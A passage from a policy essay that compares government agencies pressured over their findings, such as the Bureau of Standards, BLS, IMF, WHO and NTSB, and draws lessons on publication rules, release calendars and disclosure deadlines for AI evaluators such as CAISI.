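The federal government did fund some gun violence research. After the 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, President Obama told federal agencies to fund it again. Lott (2019), an economist who opposes many gun controls, told Congress that the Justice Department's research institute made four awards worth $2 million in October 2013. Congress provided $25 million in December 2019, which the CDC shared with the National Institutes of Health, according to KFF Health News' *Congress To Fund Gun Violence Research For The First Time Since 1990s*.

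### Phone use while driving

In 2003, researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reviewed the evidence on mobile phone use by drivers. They estimated that phone use had caused about 955 deaths and 240,000 crashes in the United States in 2002. They also drafted a letter for the Transportation secretary to send to state governors, warning that hands-free phones did not solve the problem.

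The agency published neither the review nor the letter. Jeffrey Runge, who ran it at the time, told the New York Times in 2009 that officials in the Transportation Department had urged him not to antagonize members of Congress. Legislators controlled the agency's budget and had warned it against lobbying the states. A former department official said instead that the data had been too inconclusive to publish.

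This amounted to an order for the researchers. It was closer to a choice for Runge because he agreed to it, though reluctantly and under pressure from above. No legislator is known to have threatened the agency over this review, which makes the case similar to that of the AI red-teaming report that NIST withheld in early 2025.

Two nonprofits, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen, obtained the documents through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit and released them in July 2009. The agency suffered no lasting harm, but drivers and state legislators had gone six years without the government's estimate of the danger.

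### The dismissal of the labor statistics commissioner

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the figures "RIGGED." *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation.

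The bureau kept publishing unwelcome figures. William Wiatrowski, its longtime deputy commissioner, was acting head for a year, and in that time the bureau reported job losses in some months and a jump in inflation. On August 7, 2026, it again sharply lowered its job figures for the two previous months, in the biggest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. The Senate confirmed a new commissioner a few hours later (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

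The new commissioner, Brett Matsumoto, joined the bureau as an economist in 2015. Trump's first choice, E.J. Antoni, had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report while the bureau reviewed its methods, according to Axios' *Trump taps BLS economist to lead the data agency* (2026). The White House withdrew his nomination after some Republicans objected. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change to the data or methods, and that the bureau will announce it in advance.

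A senator asked Matsumoto at his confirmation hearing whether the economy was "booming," as the president claimed. According to Sen. Alsobrooks's office (2026), he answered that a commissioner should not be "a cheerleader or a critic." The office presented this as evasion, but a commissioner can decline to interpret the figures without changing them.

The statistics have become less complete for other reasons. At the start of 2026 more than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant. The bureau had reduced the sample for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes for lack of resources. A 43-day government shutdown left the country without an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in the bureau's history. The bureau isn't known to have hidden findings in any of these cases.

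An attack on an honest agency can also reduce the value of what it publishes. Bloom and colleagues compared a newspaper-based index of economic policy uncertainty in the weeks before and after McEntarfer's dismissal. From the increase, they estimated a loss of roughly $20 billion in economic output. They also valued public trust at about $25 for every dollar of the bureau's $704 million budget, which implies a total closer to $18 billion. Both figures are rough, because the weak jobs report and new tariffs came at the same time as the dismissal and could also have increased uncertainty. One team member, Erica Groshen, is a former commissioner of the bureau.

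### The cases compared

| Case | When the attack or threat came | Who muted what | Who protected the agency or its head | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Standards, 1953 | After publication | The Commerce Department ordered it to withhold its battery reports | Scientific societies, staff and the National Academy of Sciences | Agency and director survived |
| Office of Technology Assessment | After publication | Nobody withdrew the finding; the office avoided recommendations throughout | Some legislators, without success | Closed in 1995 |
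| Agency for Health Care Policy and Research | After publication | The agency chose, under threat, to stop issuing guidelines | Not clear | Survived |
| CDC injury center | After publication | Congress barred advocacy and cut money; caution probably did the rest | Legislators who accepted limits on firearm work to save the center | Survived; its director lost his job in 1999 |
| Highway safety agency, 2003 | Before publication | The agency's head withheld the review at his superiors' urging | Nobody | Survived |
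| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | After publication | No known muting | Career staff, economists and some Republican senators | Agency survived; commissioner dismissed |

### Why Astin kept the job

Weeks could reverse his decision without a vote. He also needed help from the people who objected to it, because only a review by respected scientists could settle the dispute, and Bronk would not arrange one without Astin. The members of Congress who opposed the health agency and the CDC controlled their funding and did not need similar help from either agency.

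The bureau's staff also had unusual bargaining power. Many developed missiles and fuzes, and one of their managers warned that losing them would set back the country's guided missile program. In September 1953 the government moved about 2,000 weapons staff from the bureau to the Army and Navy, so the remaining scientists could not have made the same threat. A threat to resign works only if the government wants the staff to stay, and an administration that wanted less AI testing might welcome departures from CAISI.

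The opposition also differed. Astin's main critic was selling a product, and most scientists sided with the bureau. The back pain panel's critics were surgeons, who could claim to know more about backs than the government did. A legislator who saw doctors on both sides had an easy reason to call the science unsettled. AI companies could similarly claim to know more about their own models than the government does.

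Astin was also lucky in his personality. Martin found that the bureau's outside advisers at first considered using the dispute to replace him with someone they preferred. They defended him once he became a symbol of scientific independence, and his mild manner won over even senators who doubted the tests. Edward Condon, his predecessor, would have been harder to defend, since he was an outspoken liberal whose opponents had driven him from the post in 1951.

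McEntarfer's case is the most similar to Astin's, because in both a new administration dismissed the head of a technical agency over published results. Private economists publicly voiced concern about the data, but McEntarfer, unlike Astin, did not return. Trump had personally accused her of faking the results, which Weeks never did to Astin, so reinstating her would have meant admitting that he was wrong. The economists' objections may still have helped the bureau by making it harder to install Antoni.

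### Whether silence bought survival

The health agency, the CDC's injury center and the highway safety agency all held back in some way and survived, but this doesn't show that holding back saved them. Congress had already decided to keep the injury center when it passed the Dickey amendment in 1996, so the caution that followed can't have influenced that decision. According to Dynamic Chiropractic, the health agency's budget was cut before it made its announcement about guidelines, though giving up guidelines may have protected it in later years. Nobody is known to have proposed abolishing the highway safety agency.

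The Office of Technology Assessment is the main evidence against the idea that restraint helps an agency survive. Its staff declined to make recommendations, but that was not enough to protect the office, and opponents attacked the finding itself. The staff did not withhold findings, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if the office had withdrawn the missile study. Gibbons later suggested that no one treated the office as their own because it belonged to everyone. This fits the reputation theory described earlier, because few groups outside Congress depended on the office enough to fight for it.

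The two statistical and measurement bureaus stood by their conclusions and survived. Both did work that the government and businesses could not easily replace. Businesses, investors and the Federal Reserve use the jobs figures, so a president who abolished those figures would face opposition from well outside the agency. An AI evaluator whose results only a few officials see has no such group of users.

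### Fixed terms, release calendars and outside review

The labor statistics commissioner serves a four-year term, and the Senate confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8 in January 2024 (Fortune, 2025). She served about 18 months. A fixed term sets the date an appointment ends, but it doesn't by itself require the president to give a good reason for ending it earlier. Astin had no fixed term. The director of the Office of Technology Assessment could serve for up to six years, but the office's board could end the appointment at any time, and job security for the director would not have helped once the office had lost its funding.

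Release calendars gave better protection. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announces its publication dates in advance, so officials can't quietly hold back figures until a better moment. If a report is missing, people notice that day, whatever its findings. The highway safety review had no announced date, and the public didn't know for six years that it was missing.

A government can still cancel a publication schedule, as Antoni's proposal would have done temporarily, or leave an agency without the staff to meet it. AI evaluators also can't copy a monthly schedule exactly, because companies release models at irregular times. They could instead promise to publish at least a summary within a set number of days after a model's launch. The promise would need to cover every model they test, including those that pass, because otherwise a missing summary would not stand out.

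Outside review helped Astin because the reviewers were independent, prestigious and willing to bargain. The bureau already had a statutory visiting committee that reported to the Commerce secretary and had no duty to support the director. The committee argued for Astin's reinstatement, and several members had direct access to Weeks. NIST still has such a committee. Fewer official advisers were in place to object when the Trump administration dismissed McEntarfer, because it had already disbanded advisory boards for the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Commerce Department.

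Good reviews did not save the other agencies' programs. The back pain guideline had more than 100 reviewers, and the missile study's reviewers supported it, but neither group controlled a budget. Peer review was also one reason Office of Technology Assessment reports could take 18 months or more, and an AI evaluator may have three weeks before a launch. The evaluator could avoid the delay by publishing first and having outsiders check the work afterwards, as the academy checked the AD-X2 work.

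None of these protections addresses an order from superiors to withhold findings. Astin's supporters got him his job back, but the battery reports remained withheld. Such an order would be harder to enforce if other people already had copies. The Office of Technology Assessment delivered finished reports to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*. But the law let the office's board of legislators withhold material exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act.

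### The cases that nobody recorded

These six cases are well known because somebody fought, sued or lost a job. They can't show how often agencies give in to pressure, because histories rarely record two outcomes that are more ordinary.

Someone who studied only the famous cases of agencies attacked for their findings would overestimate the danger of publishing. In 1942 the Bureau of Standards listed about 1,200 publications of interest to the general public, and the Office of Technology Assessment later produced about 750 reports and papers. Only a few from either agency caused a lasting political dispute. Many of the others probably contained nothing that a powerful person disliked, but some must have been unwelcome and appeared without trouble.

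Officials can also suppress a finding quietly. Before its dispute over the battery additive AD-X2, the National Bureau of Standards had a smaller one over Aquella, a waterproof paint that two magazines had praised. The bureau's director, Edward Condon, wrote a letter explaining that Aquella worked no better than other coatings, and more than 20,000 people asked for copies. The governor of Georgia complained on behalf of people who wanted to sell the paint. In June 1946 the Commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, retracted the letter, and the bureau began sending out a summary of its test results instead.

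The results remained available, but readers had to work out for themselves that the paint was nothing special. Nobody resigned, and no scientific society protested. The episode is recorded mainly in NIST's own history, as a preface to the AD-X2 story. A similar change to an unpublished draft would probably have left no public record.

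## Bodies that need permission from those they examine

The Bureau of Standards could test AD-X2 without its seller's agreement because anyone could buy the powder. CAISI cannot test an unreleased American model without its developer's agreement. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Health Organization (WHO) similarly depend on the governments they assess for information and permission. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), by contrast, can investigate an accident without the consent of the companies involved.

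### How an IMF review works

The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble and reviews the economies of its more than 190 members, usually once a year. A team of economists led by a mission chief visits the country, meets officials and writes a report for the IMF's Executive Board, which represents the member governments. Member governments must take part, so they have less freedom to refuse than AI developers do. But the IMF's founding treaty generally bars it from publishing its views on a country without that country's consent.

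The IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* sets out the current rules, under which the IMF treats silence as consent to publication for most countries. A government can object, or take up to 28 days after the board's discussion to decide. If it objects, the IMF keeps a notice of the objection on its website until the report appears. The IMF's managing director will generally not recommend a loan unless the government seeking it agrees to publication.

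A government can ask the IMF to delete information that would probably disrupt financial markets, or details of a planned policy that would fail if they came out early. Political embarrassment is not a valid reason. Deletions change only the published version, so the IMF's board still sees the full text. Corrections change both versions, but they are supposed to fix only errors, ambiguous wording and misstatements of the government's views. Staff may not show the government their draft conclusions or negotiate them with it.

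The IMF published 98% of the country reports that its board discussed in 2023, according to Mandel, Naseem and colleagues (2026) in *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund’s Transparency Policy*. They say that about 15% of the published reports had deletions, not counting some debt assessments that the IMF always removes. The true share may be lower, because the underlying table appears to show 15 out of 207 reports, or 7%.

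### Self-censorship before the financial crisis

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011) examined why the IMF had failed to warn clearly of the financial crisis that began in 2007, and concluded that IMF economists had been overconfident about the financial system.

Several senior IMF staff members told the fund's Independent Evaluation Office that strong dissent could "ruin one's career." Many believed that they could criticize the largest shareholders, which have the most votes on the board, only up to a point. One said, "you're owned by these governments." Officials in some large, rich countries pressed staff to tone down criticism, though staff who worked on the United States reported no open pressure. Governments also sometimes asked the IMF to replace a mission chief or another team member. This was rare, but the office found that staff across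 the organization knew about the cases.

One IMF department surveyed its own economists in October 2009. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Area Department Survey of Staff* quotes some of their written answers. One economist asked for "less pressure to make authorities happy." Another said the department had praised a large country's policies for years and "now we have egg on our face."

The evaluators put more weight on groupthink than on self-censorship. Most IMF economists agreed with the American and British governments that those countries' banks were sound, so they had no warning to suppress. IMF staff replied that their reports on both countries had mentioned many of the weaknesses but misjudged how much they mattered (IMF 2011). The interviews also took place after the crisis, when economists might have found it easier to admit that they had been afraid than that they had been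 wrong.

Better access would not have solved the problem. The teams working on rich countries usually got the information they asked for, and much of the available data showed signs of trouble, which staff ignored or misread. An AI evaluator whose staff share a developer's assumptions could miss a danger in the same way, even if it had a legal right to examine everything.

Leadership changes may have made things worse. The IMF had three managing directors in this period, and an acting one for three months, and the evaluators thought this turnover weakened oversight of senior staff. Mission teams also changed often, and economists felt uncomfortable raising difficult subjects on their first visit to a country with a large financial system. Insecure leadership can therefore reduce candor by leaving an agency with inexperienced people, even if nobody fears dismissal.

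### Whether publication makes reports milder

Other surveys from 2005 onward asked mission chiefs directly about candor. Mannathoko's *Transparency Policy* collected the results for a later evaluation by the same watchdog.

| Survey | What mission chiefs reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Withheld information or significantly diluted messages on important issues | More than 25% |
| 2008 | Expected publication limited how candid their reports could be | 40% |
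| 2009 | Expected publication limited how candid their reports could be | More than 33% |
| 2011 | Expected publication limited how candid their reports could be | 50% |
| Survey for the later evaluation | Felt pressure to dilute reports to avoid upsetting governments | 57% |

The 2005 result is the most useful because it concerns what people did, while the others concern pressure they may have resisted. It came from 73 mission chiefs, who had little reason to exaggerate their own lack of candor. By contrast, all nine acting inspectors general in GAO's survey denied that their status had affected the release of sensitive reports.

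The pressure depended on the country. Half of the mission chiefs who had worked on advanced economies said that a country's importance to the world economy had affected their candor, compared with 20% for emerging economies and 7% for low-income ones. Corrections followed a similar pattern. IMF staff examined 30 heavily corrected reports from 2006 to 2008. Reports on countries with their own seat on the board averaged seven corrections that broke the rules, while reports on other countries averaged one.

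In 2002, IMF staff also compared 117 published reports with 97 unpublished ones and found little difference in how often they covered sensitive subjects. This is weak evidence that publication does not make reports less candid, because staff did not compare how the reports treated those subjects. A report that calls a country's banks "vulnerable to a sharp fall in house prices" and one that says they "merit continued monitoring" would both count as covering the banks. Staff may also have written all the reports cautiously, since a government could decide to publish any of them.

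The surveys suggest that once reports were published, some of the softening happened earlier, during drafting. Governments could no longer have passages deleted for political reasons, so some mission chiefs left sensitive passages out of the draft to avoid an argument, and the board never saw them either. One mission chief said that knowing a government never published its reports "allowed for a candid staff report."

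A law requiring CAISI to publish everything could have the same effect, leading testers to write blander reports for both ministers and the public. An evaluator could reduce this risk by first completing a full report for the government and legislators, then removing dangerous details from a public copy. Anyone with access to both versions could check what had changed.

The problem may persist. In consultations for the IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2024), some civil society groups still thought reports were more candid about some groups of countries than others.

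### What WHO said about China in January 2020

WHO, the United Nations' health agency, cannot send investigators into a country without its government's permission. When a new coronavirus appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan, WHO therefore relied on China for information about how dangerous the virus was.

Throughout January 2020, WHO publicly thanked China for sharing the virus's genome "immediately" and called its commitment to transparency "very impressive, and beyond words." But the Associated Press' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) found that WHO officials were privately frustrated. Three Chinese government laboratories had sequenced the genome by January 3, but China didn't release it until January 11. China took at least two weeks longer to provide detailed patient data, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced ‘Considerable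 Frustration’ With China’s Delays*.

The AP obtained recordings of WHO meetings from the week of January 6. Maria Van Kerkhove, who led WHO's technical work on the disease, said the agency had "very minimal information," too little for proper planning. Gauden Galea, WHO's head in China, said the government was giving WHO some information only 15 minutes before it appeared on state television, as BusinessDay reported. Three weeks later, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, met President Xi Jinping and publicly praised "the transparency authorities have demonstrated," according to The China Project's *COVID-19* (2020).

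WHO's defenders argue that praise kept China cooperating when the agency had no other way to get information. An international team visited China in February, but nobody can tell whether praise secured the visit, because WHO had not tried public criticism. Even with the praise, China did not cooperate fully. The Associated Press reported in *Takeaways from AP report on how the search for the coronavirus origins turned toxic* that China froze meaningful work on tracing the virus in the first weeks of the outbreak, while publicly supporting that work.

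Even if WHO was right to avoid criticizing China, it did not have to call China transparent. It could have listed the data it had and the data it was waiting for. Other governments would then have known how little data supported its advice. An AI evaluator can do the same when a developer limits its access. Apollo did so in December 2026, when it announced that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot.

In May 2021, an independent panel set up at the request of WHO's members concluded that WHO could have declared an international emergency about a week earlier than January 30, 2020, when it did so. The panel also found that WHO's rules made it too slow and too dependent on governments. It wanted WHO to be able to send investigators at short notice and publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval. It also proposed a single seven-year term for the director-general, who would then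 not need governments' votes for reelection.

In 2024, governments amended the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on outbreaks, adding a higher level of alert for pandemics. They adopted a separate pandemic agreement in 2025. Neither the amended regulations nor the agreement lets WHO investigate a country that refuses to admit it.

### Why Congress made the NTSB independent

The NTSB began work in 1967 as part of the new Transportation Department. The Senate Government Operations Committee's *SGOC report on 1966 DOT Act* (1966) had already listed among the main issues the need to keep investigations of major air accidents separate from the agency that managed aviation.

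Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of the Department of Transportation in 1974. The department sets safety rules and runs air traffic control, so to report honestly on an accident, the board may have to blame the department. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress's view that an investigating agency must be "totally separate and independent" from any other. CAISI has a similar conflict of interest because it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes the companies whose models CAISI tests.

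NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, inspect records and subpoena evidence. The board publishes its reports but cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. It therefore resembles an AI evaluator more than a regulator, except that a company cannot end an NTSB investigation by withdrawing consent.

The board still needs help from airlines and manufacturers, which take part in its investigations because they know their aircraft best. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* notes that some experts wanted the board to rely more on government laboratories and universities, to reduce the risk of bias. An AI evaluator with a legal right to test a model might similarly need the developer's engineers to explain it.

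But the NTSB can continue an investigation without a company's goodwill, so the board can threaten the company instead of the other way around. In June 2024, after Boeing gave reporters unreleased details of an investigation into one of its aircraft, the NTSB cut off the company's access to information from that investigation.

### What legal access did not solve

A right to investigate does not protect the investigators' jobs. The president nominates the five members of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The law that made the board independent allows the president to remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

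In May 2025 the Trump administration removed Alvin Brown without giving any of these reasons, according to Democracy Forward, the legal group representing him. His term ran until the end of 2026. In March 2026 the White House dismissed another member, Todd Inman, accusing him of misconduct, which he denies. Fortune (2026) reported that Inman had been the lead board member at the scene of the January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people. Neither man is known to have lost his post over a finding.

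On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). On October 31, a federal court dismissed Brown's lawsuits, holding that Congress cannot protect NTSB members from removal because they exercise executive power (Krumins, Price and Abufarha, 2026, *Brown v. Trump*). A law that gave CAISI's director the same protection might therefore fail in court.

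The dismissals have not silenced the board. At public hearings in the summer of 2025, after Brown's removal, its chair sharply criticized the Federal Aviation Administration over the Washington collision. The board's structure may have helped, because the president would have to replace several members to control its votes. Public pressure may also have helped, because people demand an explanation when a crash kills 67 people. An AI evaluator with a single director has no other members who could outvote a compliant director, and people outside it may not know when a model has failed a test.

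### When a threat to withdraw works

A threat to stop cooperating should be most effective when the assessor will need the same party again and nobody else can examine it. An assessor that will never return loses nothing by offending the other party. If others can examine that party, the assessor also gains less by hiding a problem, because someone else may reveal it.

| Relationship | Will the assessor need cooperation again? | Can others look? | What happened |
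|---|---|---|---|
| WHO and China, January 2020 | Yes, within days | Hardly at all | WHO praised China in public and complained in private |
| IMF and a large, rich country | Yes, every year | Yes, banks and outside economists can | Staff often felt pressure to soften reports |
| IMF and a borrowing country | Yes, but the country also needs the loan | To some extent | The IMF published all loan-related reports in 2023 |
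| NTSB and a manufacturer | Yes, but the law can compel it | Rarely, without the wreckage and records | The board publishes its reports |

The WHO case fits this explanation well, but the IMF's relations with rich countries do not, because staff felt the most pressure over the economies that outsiders could study most easily. Those countries' power on the IMF's board explains the pressure better. The comparison suggests that an evaluator may have more to fear from the people who control it than from losing access. CAISI faces both dangers, since it needs American developers' consent and works for an administration that wants those developers to succeed.

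Borrowing countries accept publication because they want something from the IMF. A government could create a similar incentive for AI developers by buying only models that its evaluator had tested under agreed publication rules. A developer could still refuse a test, but it would lose sales.

The evaluator could also copy the IMF's notices about unpublished reports. If it had to announce that it had tested a model and that the developer objected to publication, customers could ask the developer why it objected. The notice would reveal no dangerous details.

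### Whether a quiet warning is enough

An evaluator that publishes nothing may still do its job if it warns the developer privately and the developer fixes the flaw. This argument is strong for an unreleased model. In the hospital example, the model puts no hospital at risk until it launches, so a private warning three weeks before launch could prevent all the harm. Publishing the method immediately would help attackers if the fix were incomplete.

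Private advice can also be franker. In the IMF's 2008 survey, 44% of responding governments said that staff were more candid with them outside the written report, and about a third said so in 2011. In the survey for the later evaluation, almost a third of governments said that fear of public disclosure made them less willing to discuss sensitive subjects with the IMF. AI developers might similarly share less with an evaluator that published everything.

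However, these surveys do not show that governments acted on the advice. In the best AI example, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI found a way around them, but the institute could not check the final result.

The argument is weaker once people are using the model. A developer may delay a fix that would make its product slower or less useful, and users cannot protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. The argument fails almost completely for a model with published weights, because the developer cannot repair copies people have already downloaded.

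Security researchers often warn a software company about a flaw privately, then publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. Suppose AI developers fix 80% of flaws in a released model 10 days after a private warning, and ignore the rest for a year unless the evaluator publishes. Publication always produces a fix within five days, but attackers can use the information until then. With a 90-day deadline, the remaining 20% would be fixed within 95 days of the warning, and those are the only flaws the evaluator would have to publish before they were fixed.

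| What the evaluator does | Average time until the fix | Average time attackers can use the published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 5 days | 5 days |
| Warns privately, with no deadline | 81 days | None |
| Warns privately, then publishes after 30 days if there is no fix | 15 days | 1 day |

With these numbers, a private warning without a deadline is by far the slowest option, because a few developers ignore it. Adding a deadline removes most of the delay and gives attackers little extra help. Immediate publication would be better only if attackers were already likely to know about the flaw.

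But a deadline works only if the developer believes that the evaluator will publish. An evaluator that fears losing access may keep extending the deadline, and one under orders not to publish cannot enforce it. During the reported halt in June 2026, a developer that ignored a private warning from CAISI would have had little reason to expect a public one. Writing the deadline into the access agreement before the test would help an evaluator that fears losing access, because it would not have to decide afterwards whether to offend the developer.
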